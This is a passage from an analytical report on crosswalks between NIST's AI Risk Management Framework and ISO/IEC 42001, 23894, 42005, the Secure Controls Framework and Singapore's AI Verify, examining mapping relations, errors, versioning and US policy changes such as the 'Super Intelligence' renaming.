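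Joining two crosswalks is logically safe for some relations. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A must be a subset of C, and the same holds for "equal". But if A intersects with B and B intersects with C, A and C may not overlap at all. A plain crosswalk doesn't record which relation applies, so any match between A and C inferred by joining plain crosswalks needs to be checked directly.

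Even the safe cases depend on correct labels and a consistent purpose. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, since each mapping has its own use case. Errors also accumulate as mappings are chained. If a mapper gets 90% of labels right and the mistakes are independent, every label is right 81% of the time in a chain of two and about 73% of the time in a chain of three.

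### A typed mapping of the AI RMF

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a catalogue of security and compliance controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* explains that human experts have mapped more than 260 laws, regulations and frameworks to the catalogue, using NIST's five relations. The AI RMF's turn is in a nine-page table of March 2026, also called *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026). Each row has a rationale, a relation and a strength score. These are five of them:

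| AI RMF item | SCF control | Relation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3: match risk management to risk tolerance | RSK-01: risk management programme | Subset of | 10 |
| Govern 1.3: match risk management to risk tolerance | RSK-01.3: risk tolerance | Intersects with | 5 |
| Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerances | RSK-01.3: risk tolerance | Equal | 10 |
| Measure 1.3: involve internal experts or independent assessors | AAT-11.2: ongoing assessments | Equal | 10 |
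| Measure 2.6: evaluate and demonstrate safety | AAT-10.4: safety demonstration | Intersects with | 8 |

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) table is far more informative than the plain row for Govern 1.3. It has 11 rows for that item, one marked "subset of" and ten marked "intersects with". In the SCF's key, "subset of" means that the SCF control contains everything in the AI RMF item and more. So a company can see that the mapper thinks RSK-01 covers Govern 1.3 completely and each of the other ten controls covers only part of it.

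RSK-01 isn't a superset of Govern 1.3 by the definition above, so the mapper appears to be wrong. RSK-01 calls for mechanisms to put risk management controls into practice. A company could have those and still never adjust the amount of risk management to its risk tolerance, which is the point of Govern 1.3. RSK-01 covers a wider subject but doesn't include that condition.

A row marked "equal" can also be a loose match. The row pairing Measure 1.3 with AAT-11.2 has the highest score, but the two differ on who can do the assessment. Under Measure 1.3, a company can rely on internal experts alone, while AAT-11.2 asks for assessments "with independent assessors and stakeholders" who did not take part in development. If Larch uses only its own staff from another department, it can meet Measure 1.3 and, on a natural reading, fail AAT-11.2. This is the difference that matters to a company deciding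 whether it needs an outside auditor.

A contradiction appears further down the table. It lists AAT-17, on identifying and tracking AI risks, as equal to both Measure 3.1, which covers the same subject, and Measure 2.2, which covers protecting and properly sampling the people who take part in evaluations. The two labels can't both be right, because they would make Measures 2.2 and 3.1 equal to each other despite their different subjects.

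The labels can also be too cautious. AAT-10.4 repeats part of Measure 2.6 nearly word for word and adds nothing to it, so "superset of" seems a better description than "intersects with". A handful of rows can't establish the error rate for the whole table. But a reader can find these mistakes only because the mapper specified how the items are related. A plain crosswalk would mark each pair only as related, which is correct for all five rows.

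The strength scores also need careful reading. Barrett, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, give NIST's rules for a scale from 0 to 10. Equal items score 10, and items that overlap and are much more alike than different score 7 to 9, but there is "no prescribed methodology" for choosing the number. The SCF also gives a 10 to "subset of", so its 10 can mean that a control covers an item completely, even when the control is much broader. An 8 from one mapper may therefore not be comparable with an 8 from another, and neither means that a company has done 80% of the work.

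The SCF also claims that one of its controls can satisfy requirements in dozens of laws at once. A company that uses an SCF control to map the AI RMF to the EU's AI Act is joining two crosswalks. The result will often be unreliable because so many rows are marked "intersects with".

### How people make a crosswalk

Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to first write down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of item it will compare, its direction and how complete it will be. One sentence can be enough, such as "Auditors need to know which requirements of standard A help to satisfy framework B."

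The mapper then chooses the focal document, whose items structure the table. In NIST's programme this is always a NIST publication, and the other text is the reference document. A reader can see which focal items have no match because their rows are empty, but unmatched reference items don't appear in the table. NIST therefore asks the developer whether the mapping is "comprehensive", and the answer must be no if any reference item has no match. A yes means that every reference item appears in some row, but not that the focal document satisfies them all.

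Both documents need fixed versions. Barrett and colleagues ask for the reference document's version, publication date and amendments, and the crosswalk has a version number of its own. A major new version may require users to change what they have already done, a minor one only adds relations, and an administrative one corrects things like spelling. For example, the ISO clauses in the table that opened this section come from a final draft, so a careful user has to check them against the published standard.

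Next the mapper splits the texts into items. Barrett and colleagues advise working at the lowest practical level and dividing any reference item that has more than one main topic. Under Measure 2.6, for instance, an organisation should evaluate safety regularly, keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, make sure the system can fail safely, and use metrics that reflect factors such as response times. If the mapper doesn't divide this measure, it will "intersect with" almost any safety control.

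Dividing items into smaller parts makes mapping take much longer. The AI RMF's 72 subcategories and the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 make 2,736 possible pairs. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 91 hours. Dividing every item into three would increase this to 24,624 pairs and 821 hours. Scarfone and colleagues accept that mappers will usually record only the strongest direct relations.

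For each pair that looks promising, the mapper chooses a relation and should write down the reason. Scarfone and colleagues suggest also looking at the pair from the other direction, which sometimes reveals a relation the mapper missed. In NIST's guidance, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to seek the rationale and relation that maximise the strength score. This seems unhelpful for compliance because it pushes the mapper towards the stronger claim in doubtful cases, when a company that relies on the crosswalk to decide what it can skip would be safer with the weaker one.

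Other experts should review a sample of the mapping before the mapper completes the whole table. For NIST's online catalogue of mappings, NIST staff then screen the submission and open it to public comment for 30 days. The developer has another 30 days to respond, and NIST may bring in outside experts. After publication, a major revision goes through the whole review again, and a minor one goes through another 30 days of comment. NIST or the developer can archive a mapping when its reference document becomes obsolete.

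An easier way to publish an AI RMF crosswalk is through NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a page of crosswalks submitted by users of the framework. Submitting one takes only an email with a short description and a link. Before listing a crosswalk, NIST staff check that it maps the AI RMF to a resource that is free online, reflects the AI RMF accurately and doesn't advertise anything. The rules don't require it to be accurate about the other document. NIST also seems to apply the free-resource rule loosely, because the page includes crosswalks to ISO/IEC standards that ISO sells. A reader who hasn't bought the standard sees only a clause number and a title, and can't check the row.

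### Agreement between mappers

Crosswalks depend so much on judgement that it would be useful to know whether two competent people would produce the same one, but there is little evidence on this. The most relevant study comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compares policy documents under 15 headings, such as data quality and information sharing. Three AI safety researchers scored how similar two documents were under each heading, from 0 (almost entirely different) to 5 (almost identical). They compared the research agenda of Britain's AISI with the 2023 US executive order on AI and with the 2025 US AI Action Plan.

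Semitsu and colleagues describe the agreement between their three experts as high, but the published scores are somewhat less reassuring. All three experts gave the same score in 8 of the 30 comparisons, and in 11 the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. On security in the Action Plan, one expert gave 0 and another 3. The average difference between two experts was about 0.8 points. The experts also worked from the same extracts, summaries and written comparison, all prepared by a language model, so they had less to disagree about than people who start from the full documents. They scored similarity, which is easier to judge than whether meeting one text would satisfy the other.

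The study also tested five language models on the same task. On average, their scores differed from the experts' by one to two points, more than the experts' scores differed from each other. The models also disagreed with each other when given the same instructions and extracts, and the choice of model affected the result more than the choice of expert. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that models should draft the summaries and flag differences for people to review, and that a serious automated crosswalk should combine several models.

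That conclusion may already be too pessimistic about accuracy. The five models had downloadable weights, the smallest had about 30 billion parameters, and all were well behind the best models of late 2026. The prompts included no worked examples or detailed scoring guide, which the paper gives as a likely cause of the gap. But even with a stronger model, people would still need to define the relation first. If nobody has decided whether "equal" refers to words or results, two perfect readers could still give different answers.

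*AspisAI* (2026) instead describes a system in which a language model proposes links between standards and a conventional program with fixed rules accepts or rejects each one. Running the model repeatedly shows how stable the accepted links are. These checks are a sensible guard against invented clause numbers and careless output, but a stable link can still be wrong. If the model always reads "or" as "and", and the fixed rules don't test for it, every run will produce the same error.

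For now, the most practical safeguard is probably to have two people map a sample separately, compare their labels and publish the rate of disagreement alongside the table. This takes little work compared with the full mapping, and it would help users judge how far to trust a single row.

### Reading a filled row

A reader can infer from a filled row in a plain crosswalk that the mapper thought two items were related closely enough to read together. So when Larch's staff write up Govern 1.3, they have good reason to open the risk assessment they prepared for clause 6.1.2, and they may be able to reuse much of it. A typed row also lets the reader infer which item the mapper thought was more demanding.

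A reader cannot infer from a row that meeting one item satisfies the other, though some descriptions of crosswalks encourage this mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework "can be used to meet the criteria of the other". NIST is more careful, cautioning that inclusion on its list of crosswalks "does not imply NIST endorsement" of the other resource, or that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

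Two closely matched items can come from documents with different purposes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks match individual controls and neglect differences in the documents' legal status, who or what they govern, and what they count as a risk, so that a mapping "silently fails". For example, a crosswalk may pair two items called "risk assessment", one about risks to the company's objectives and the other about harm to the public. A company could do the first thoroughly by studying lost sales and lawsuits, without assessing harm to the public at all.

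A row is also not evidence about any particular system, because the mapper compared two texts and may never have seen Larch 2. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) condenses 154 obligations from three frameworks into 12 controls for transport systems, and states that its results don't establish that anyone is ready to comply.

A reader can conclude even less from an empty row than from a filled one. The mapper may have looked carefully and found nothing, recorded only the strongest relations, or worked from an edition that didn't yet contain the matching clause. Unless the crosswalk's documentation rules out the last two explanations, Larch can't treat the empty row as a gap in either framework and has to search the other text itself.

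## Aligning NIST guidance with ISO standards

NIST's website has four current crosswalks between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC standards. Separate crosswalks cover ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 (guidance on managing AI risks) and ISO/IEC 42005 (assessing how an AI system could affect people and society). The fourth covers both ISO/IEC 5338 (the life cycle of AI systems) and ISO/IEC 5339 (AI applications).

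All four crosswalks came from outside NIST. According to NIST's list, Microsoft provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, provided the other three. INCITS's AI group also prepares the American position in SC 42, so its members probably know the ISO texts well.

| ISO/IEC standard | Provider and date | Version of the ISO/IEC text | What it matches in the AI RMF |
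|---|---|---|---|
| 42001 | Microsoft, undated | Final draft | All 72 subcategories |
| 23894 | INCITS/AI, August 2025 | Published standard of 2023 | The four functions |
| 42005 | INCITS/AI, August 2025 | Enquiry draft | The 19 categories |
| 5338 and 5339 | INCITS, April 2024 | Published standards of 2023 and 2024 | Mostly diagrams, plus a table of trustworthiness characteristics |

ISO published the final text of ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025, so the crosswalk, which NIST dates to August, was already one version behind.

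Only the ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk has had a proper update. NIST released the first version, *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), as a draft for comment on the day it published the AI RMF, and based it on ISO's final draft. The replacement uses the published standard and adds four clauses missing from the first version. One of them, 6.4.4 on risk evaluation, covers the step where an organisation compares a risk with its limits and decides whether to act. For two and a half years, companies using the first version had directions for estimating a risk but not for this step.

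The new version has an inconsistency too. Its notes on NIST's website list clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as having no match in the AI RMF, but its table matches clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, to the Govern function. That would mean the AI RMF covers arranging a consultation but not holding one, which can't be right, because Govern 5.1 is about collecting feedback from people outside the development team.

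### Two rows of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk

The crosswalk maps Govern 1.3, on matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance, to three ISO clauses. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Clause 6.1.2 requires a repeatable method for finding, analysing and ranking risks. Clause 6.1.3 requires a plan for treating them, a comparison of the chosen controls with those in Annex A, and management's approval of the risks that remain.

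The row doesn't show two gaps between Govern 1.3 and the three ISO clauses. Suppose Larch has two AI systems, Larch 2 and a small program that sorts its own support emails. Under Govern 1.3, Larch needs a way to decide that the email sorter gets an afternoon's review and Larch 2 gets several months. It could meet all three ISO clauses without one, by putting both systems through the same long procedure. A company that had done only what Govern 1.3 describes would have no statement of applicability and no signed approval, and an ISO auditor would fail it on both.

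The row for Govern 1.3 also leaves out clause 6.1.4, the assessment of an AI system's impact on people and society. The same table lists that clause under Manage 1.3, which covers responses to high-priority risks. Staff who work only from the Govern 1.3 row could prepare a risk file that lacks the assessment dealing most directly with the public.

Measure 2.6, on safety, is a better test of how the crosswalk handles testing. The previous section divided it into four conditions: regular safety evaluation, remaining risk within the tolerance, safe failure, and metrics for things like response times. In NIST's copy of the table, the ISO side of the row has four entries:

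- 8.2, on assessing AI risks
- B.6.2.4, on verifying and validating the system
- B.6.2.6, on running and monitoring it
- B.6.2.8, on keeping logs of events

The B numbers refer to Annex B, which gives advice on carrying out the controls in Annex A. Verification and validation are a fair match for regular evaluation, and monitoring and logs can supply some of the metrics. None of the four entries is specifically about safe failure. They also don't require the remaining risk to stay within a limit, because a risk assessment can be complete and well documented and still show that the risk is too high. Larch's record of two successes in 5,000 malicious attempts would help it under both frameworks. An ISO auditor would mostly want to know whether Larch had planned the test, set criteria for it and kept the results. For Measure 2.6, it also matters that two successes were within Larch's limit.

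Other rows about testing are less reliable. Measure 2.1 covers documenting test sets, metrics and tools, but the first ISO entry beside it is "Communication of incidents". Measure 2.7, on evaluating security, has seven entries, but verification and validation isn't among them. Anyone who filtered the table by that control to find all the testing rows would miss security testing, which may be the most important kind for Larch 2.

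The table gives each of the 72 subcategories at least one match and includes all 38 ISO controls, but it omits three clauses that every certified organisation must meet: 4.2 on the needs of interested parties, 6.3 on planning changes, and 8.1 on operational planning and control. A company that used the table as its checklist for certification would miss these requirements until its auditor raised them.

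The table also contains plain errors. The row for Map 1.4 gives B.2.2 the title "Customers", but elsewhere B.2.2 is the AI policy and customers are B.10.4. The row for Govern 3.2 lists "B.3.2 Management review inputs", which combines one item's number with another's title. Govern 5.2 appears twice, with different matches each time. Such mistakes are easy to make in a long table, and a second reader would probably have caught them.

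### Requirements, outcomes and what they apply to

The AI RMF and the ISO standards are hard to align mainly because they are different kinds of document. The AI RMF describes outcomes, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check. For example, Govern 2.2 describes staff and partners who receive training in AI risk management. The crosswalk matches it to clause 7.2, which requires an organisation to make sure its people are competent, through education, training or experience, and to keep evidence of it. A company that hires ten experienced safety engineers and files their CVs may meet clause 7.2 without training anyone. It could also achieve the outcome in Govern 2.2 by training all its staff and partners well, but fail clause 7.2 because it kept no records.

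An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier needs records because it has to reach the same conclusion as any other competent certifier. NIST did not write the AI RMF for certification, so it could describe what good practice achieves without specifying the evidence needed to prove it. A company moving from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore expect to spend much of its time on evidence, even where its practice is already good.

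ISO/IEC 42001 is also about an organisation, whereas much of the Measure function is about a particular AI system. Measure 4.2 covers whether a system in use performs consistently as intended, judged with the help of experts in the field. One of the ISO entries listed beside it is 9.2.1, the general clause on internal audits, which check whether the management system follows the standard and the organisation's own rules. If Larch 2 started to give worse medical answers in Portuguese after an update, an internal audit could find that the monitoring team meets every month, keeps minutes and follows its procedure, and report no problem, even if the team had never checked the answers in Portuguese.

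ISO/IEC 42005 comes closer to producing evidence about Larch 2 itself, because an impact assessment looks at one system and the people it affects. But *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* leaves 8 of the AI RMF's 19 categories blank, including the choice of test methods and metrics (Measure 1) and everything under Manage. These blanks seem to reflect real gaps in the standard's coverage, since a standard for describing possible harm has little reason to cover how a company measures or reduces it.

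### Shared words and different levels of detail

"Risk" has slightly different meanings in the two sets of documents. The AI RMF combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". Suppose a developer knows that its model, which has millions of conversations a day, reveals a stranger's address in one of every million. Under the AI RMF, this is a risk with a probability of almost 100%. A strict reader of the ISO definition could say that there is almost no uncertainty, so the leak is an existing fault and belongs in the list of corrective actions. The developer has to fix the leak either way, but would record it in different files depending on the definition.

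The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 use "evaluation" differently. In the AI RMF, it usually means examining a system, often by testing it. In ISO/IEC 23894, risk evaluation means comparing a risk with set criteria, while clause 5.6, titled "Evaluation", is about whether the organisation's risk management works. INCITS/AI was right to match clause 5.6 to Govern and Manage rather than Measure, where a search for the word would lead most people. This is why someone who knows both texts has to make the mapping.

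The documents also divide trustworthiness differently. NIST's published crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 lists no ISO match for two of the AI RMF's seven characteristics, "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". ISO/IEC 5339 includes controllability, predictability and dependability, which have no match in the AI RMF. A test showing that an operator can stop Larch 2 within two seconds would count towards safety in the AI RMF and controllability in ISO/IEC 5339. The crosswalk therefore understates the overlap between the two documents, at least for safety.

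Even where the meanings agree, one side may be far more detailed than the other. The single ISO control on verification and validation appears in 12 rows of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, including those on human test subjects, on whether the test metrics work, and on whether to go ahead with a system. An organisation that has met the control has done something relevant to all 12 rows but may not have completed what any of them requires.

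The four crosswalks differ in their level of detail. Suppose Larch wants to know what ISO offers on risks from other companies' software. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk lists two controls for Govern 6.1, on suppliers and on dividing responsibilities. The ISO/IEC 42005 crosswalk leaves Govern 6 blank. The ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk matches only whole functions, so its Govern row lists ten entries about leadership, resources and so on, without showing which apply to suppliers.

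### Price and speed

NIST's documents are free, but ISO sells most of its standards, and checking all four crosswalks requires obtaining five of them. The cost is trivial for a large company, but it matters to a small developer, or to a journalist or campaigner who wants to check a company's claim that its NIST work "covers" ISO. Enforcing NIST's free-resource rule would mean dropping every crosswalk in this section, so the exception is probably sensible.

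The difference in speed between NIST and ISO is harder to reconcile. NIST can publish a new text after one or two rounds of comments. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a new emphasis on agents. NIST (2026) gave the public 39 days to comment, until 18 December. ISO's enquiry vote alone takes three months. NIST includes the year in the report's number because it expects to replace the edition. A crosswalk from an ISO standard to the 2026 edition could be obsolete before the next ISO revision reaches a vote.

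ISO's slower process suits certification, which needs a text that stays the same long enough for certifiers to train auditors and for companies to complete an audit. If ISO/IEC 42001 changed every year, two companies with the same certificate might have met different requirements. New kinds of attack belong in a report that NIST can revise next year, while the duty to keep track of them can safely go in a standard that changes once or twice a decade. Crosswalks would last longer if they linked that duty to the NIST report without mapping the individual attacks it lists.

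### A framework under revision

According to its website, NIST is revising *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove certain references, such as those to diversity, but few of the framework's 72 subcategories contain any of them.

Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 mention demographic diversity. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact, which isn't quite the same as climate change, so NIST might keep it. None of the three mentions misinformation. If NIST only deleted words, someone could repair the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk in an afternoon.

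Renumbering would do more damage. If NIST dropped Govern 3.1 and moved the next item up, the new Govern 3.1 would be about how people oversee AI systems. The old crosswalk would still list two ISO items beside that number, on human resources and on assessing impacts on individuals, which the mapper had chosen to match the old item on diverse teams. Readers would see no sign of the error in that row. NIST could prevent this by leaving a gap in the numbering, as legislatures often do when they repeal part of a law.

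Revising the AI RMF won't change the ISO standards. ISO/IEC 42001 will still have its control on assessing societal impacts, which the crosswalk now matches to Measure 2.12, among others. Deletions from the AI RMF would therefore leave ISO clauses with fewer matches, and a company that used only the revised framework would be less prepared for an ISO audit than one that used the 2023 version.

### "Super intelligence" in American documents

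On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, whose purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes, regulations, contracts and documents issued earlier stay as they are. The 2023 AI RMF and the crosswalks to it therefore keep their names and wording. A revised AI RMF would be a new document, so NIST would probably have to write it in the new terms.

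NIST's drafts already show the change. The AI RMF is numbered NIST AI 100-1, and the previous edition of the adversarial machine learning report was AI 100-2, but the new edition is Special Publication (SP) 2400-102. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) refers to "SI systems" throughout its abstract, though its keywords still include "artificial intelligence". The term also appears in documents on other subjects. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), about a draft on technology risk in general, lists super intelligence with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains.

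For now, federal agencies use both "AI" and "SI". NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* has a heading about "Using AI to Enhance Productivity" directly above a sentence about using SI to do so. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the same mixture at the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". A developer that reports to both California and the federal government may therefore need both terms for the same model.

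The change could disrupt mappings that rely on ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terms. The simplest problem is that a compliance program searching for "AI system" in a NIST draft and an ISO standard will find it only in the ISO text. Hamin's keywords help, as does a line in the program that treats the two terms as the same.

The definitions aren't exactly the same, though. The AI RMF's definition of an AI system, which NIST adapted from ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD's recommendation on AI, covers systems that produce outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That list is open, and the ISO definition also names content. The order instead takes its definition of SI from an American statute with a closed list, under which the system must "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". It's unclear whether a poem is any of these, but a court or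 an agency would very likely say that a language model is covered, since it works by predicting the next piece of text. Although the AI RMF's link to ISO was explicit, a mapper can no longer mark the order's definition "equal" to ISO's without thinking about it.

Readers abroad may also misunderstand the scope. Outside the US government, as Giella notes, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order applies the term "super intelligence" even to a spam filter. A standards official in Tokyo or Berlin who saw a draft on "SI systems" could reasonably assume it dealt only with the most powerful models and leave it out of a crosswalk about ordinary business software.

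For now, a note at the top of each crosswalk would be enough, but the problem could become more serious if the legal definition changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress and address whether it should replace the existing one. That period ended on 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition limited to very capable systems, NIST's term would cover only part of what ISO means by AI, and every row that treats the two as equivalent would need review. Congress may not go along. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who expects Congress to keep calling the technology artificial intelligence, except for models that come close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

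### The condition of CAISSI

NIST's laboratory maintains the AI RMF, so the crosswalks don't depend directly on CAISSI, but American guidance on testing advanced models does, and CAISSI is struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the centre has no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

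Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the closer connection might bring the centre more influence and money. The former officials spoke anonymously and the White House didn't answer specific questions, so the extent of the arrangement is uncertain. Even so, it could make other countries less willing to accept the centre's proposals. European or Japanese experts can check the reasoning behind the centre's published methods, but they have to trust the centre about results it doesn't publish.

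The same story reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why it no longer released its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. But on 24 November, 16 days after the story, NIST published the centre's draft guide to uplift studies, so the centre can evidently still publish advice on how to test. The guide doesn't replace the test results on actual models that Congress was asking about. Advice on methods matters more for alignment with ISO, because a standards committee can use a method without knowing how any particular model scored, but the results matter more to a government deciding whether to trust an American evaluation of Larch 2.

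### What NIST has done about the mismatch

NIST promised in the AI RMF to keep aligning it with international standards. In 2024 it followed up with a plan for global engagement on AI standards, which set priorities for American work in the standards bodies. Terminology and testing methods were among the most urgent. The plan can't produce standards itself, so its value depends on whether people write proposals and attend committee meetings for several years.

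The most concrete effort since then is the zero drafts project, which NIST announced in March 2025. It aims to deal with differences before there are two texts to compare. If a standards body keeps most of a zero draft, American guidance and the international standard will start from the same words. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) describes the sequence as a concept paper, a first draft, more rounds of comment, and then submission to a standards body. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, people can contribute by email, through listening sessions, or through NIST's AI consortium and a working group on AI standards.

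After 20 months, the project has produced one full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), which came out at the end of July 2026. It has templates for describing datasets and models to the public. Its scope is narrower than that of the September 2025 outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), which was about transparency between all the parties involved with an AI system. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), the comment period ends on 16 September, and further rounds will follow before NIST submits anything. If the next version appears under the new naming rule, NIST may have to write "SI" in a text meant for committees that use "AI", and those committees will have to change it back.

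The second topic is testing, for which NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* is still an outline. NIST says the eventual draft will give organisations a general approach based on clear concepts and their own objectives, and won't focus on specific test methods. This makes agreement at ISO more likely, but it also means that two laboratories could follow the resulting standard and still run tests too different to compare.

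NIST chose these two topics from the four it had offered. It postponed the other two, measures against synthetic content and maps of concepts and terminology, but may return to them if it extends the pilot. Postponing the terminology maps looks like a mistake in hindsight, because the new name has caused confusion since September 2026 and an agreed table of terms would be about the easiest way to limit it. When NIST made the choice, though, it could reasonably think that ISO/IEC 22989 already covered most of the terminology, and the public had asked for other things.

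Work on a shared vocabulary has so far produced little beyond a definition of "AI system" with a common origin. In the ISO/IEC 5339 crosswalk, for example, "safe" has no match. Versioned mappings have done a little better. The ISO/IEC 23894 update names the edition it uses, explains its notation and lists the clause that has no match, and NIST has marked the old version as superseded. But the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, which a company seeking certification is most likely to use, has no date, and nobody has updated it for the published standard.

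Updating all 72 rows of Microsoft's crosswalk would take 12 hours at ten minutes a row. The row for Govern 1.3, for example, could state that it compares AI RMF 1.0 with ISO/IEC 42001:2023, that the two provisions intersect, that "AI system" is used as defined in ISO/IEC 22989, and when someone last checked the row. But no one is responsible for these updates. NIST reviews crosswalks when people submit them, and Microsoft has no duty to keep a free document current. NIST could add an expiry date to each listing and remove any crosswalk whose provider hadn't confirmed it within a year of a new edition of either document.

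## Crosswalks between NIST and Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Microsoft had to interpret both texts itself when it matched the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's crosswalks with Singapore, Japan and South Korea ought to be more reliable, because in each case NIST worked with an organisation that knew its own country's framework, and the two could ask each other questions. If a company still can't tell from these crosswalks which parts of a framework it has met, the problem is probably with the method.

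### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched AI Verify in May 2022. It is a voluntary self-assessment with two parts, a checklist and a software toolkit. The 2025 edition of the checklist, IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has just over 100 checks under 11 principles, such as safety, fairness and accountability. Each check describes an action and the evidence for it, and the company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A". The toolkit runs technical tests on a model and builds a report. In the early version that the AI Verify Foundation (2023) describes, the tests covered fairness, explainability and robustness, and they didn't work on language models.

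NIST and IMDA finished their joint crosswalk in October 2023. The table from NIST (2023) lists AI Verify item numbers beside each of the AI RMF's 19 categories, without explanation. The row for Govern 1, on policies and procedures for managing AI risk, has 17 references to nine parts of AI Verify. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the mapping leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the AI RMF has no tests to match them.

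AI Verify has already been renumbered, as the AI RMF may be, and some of this table's references are now wrong. Three of the 17 references for Govern 1 (3.14.1, 10.1.2 and 12.1) don't exist in the 2025 edition of AI Verify. References that still exist can be more misleading. The 2023 table matches all three NIST categories on third parties to item 9.5, but in the 2025 edition 9.5 covers roles inside the company and 9.7 covers suppliers. NIST's list still had the 2023 table in June 2026, without a warning. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, also cites several items from AI Verify's section 12, which no longer exists.

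In May 2025 IMDA extended AI Verify to generative AI and provided a second crosswalk, to NIST's Generative AI Profile. It covers 212 suggested actions, each with at least one match. This seems to be partly because IMDA wrote parts of the update from NIST's text. Outcome 4.10 in AI Verify repeats Map 2.3, on scientific integrity in testing, almost word for word, and outcome 9.11 does the same with Manage 2.1. The item numbers in the 2023 crosswalk stop at 4.6 and 9.5, so both outcomes are probably new. The second crosswalk therefore partly records that Singapore adopted some of NIST's framework, which helps companies more than a table of loosely similar items would.

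Some of the matches are still weak. Nineteen actions are matched to a single item, 9.10.1, on collecting feedback from outsiders. The second crosswalk also includes technical tests, matching nine actions to item 4.1.1. Under that item, a company runs benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and its own staff decide whether the scores are acceptable. Larch could truthfully tick "Yes" even if Larch 2 did badly on a safety benchmark.

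### Would an AI Verify report satisfy Govern 1?

Suppose Larch has an AI Verify report on Larch 2 and wants to know whether it has met Govern 1. The 2025 crosswalk lists 20 actions under that category. The table below pairs five points from Govern 1 and its actions with the matching AI Verify items. For the three actions under Govern 1.3, it uses the copy of NIST's wording on myctrl.tools.

| NIST's text | AI Verify item | What the item covers | Is a "Yes" enough? |
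|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.1: understand and manage legal requirements involving AI | 8.3.1 | Following data protection, copyright and similar rules | Only for those rules |
| GV-1.3-002: set minimum thresholds for performance | 4.3.1 and 5.12.1 | A documented risk assessment; managing the risks of model updates | No, neither item includes a threshold |
| GV-1.3-003: write a test plan before developing highly capable models | 4.4.1 | Assessing possible misuse, such as hacking, before deployment | Not if the plan came after development |
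| GV-1.3-007: plan how to halt a system with unacceptable risk | 4.3.1 | The same plan, as part of the evidence | Yes |
| Govern 1.7: retire AI systems safely | 9.4.1 | A manual for deactivating a model | Yes |

The difference in timing matters most to a frontier developer. Larch could train Larch 2, write its first plan for testing the model's hacking ability a month later, and still correctly tick "Yes" for 4.4.1, but by then it would be too late to follow NIST's advice.

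The crosswalk also maps two of the three actions on keeping an inventory of AI systems only to an item about protecting models and data, although item 9.12.1 covers such an inventory and is a better match. However, AI Verify fits Govern 1.3 better than the ISO clauses did. Under item 4.2.1, a company rates how much harm a system could do and justifies the controls it applies. This would give Larch a documented reason to spend an afternoon reviewing its email sorter and several months on Larch 2.

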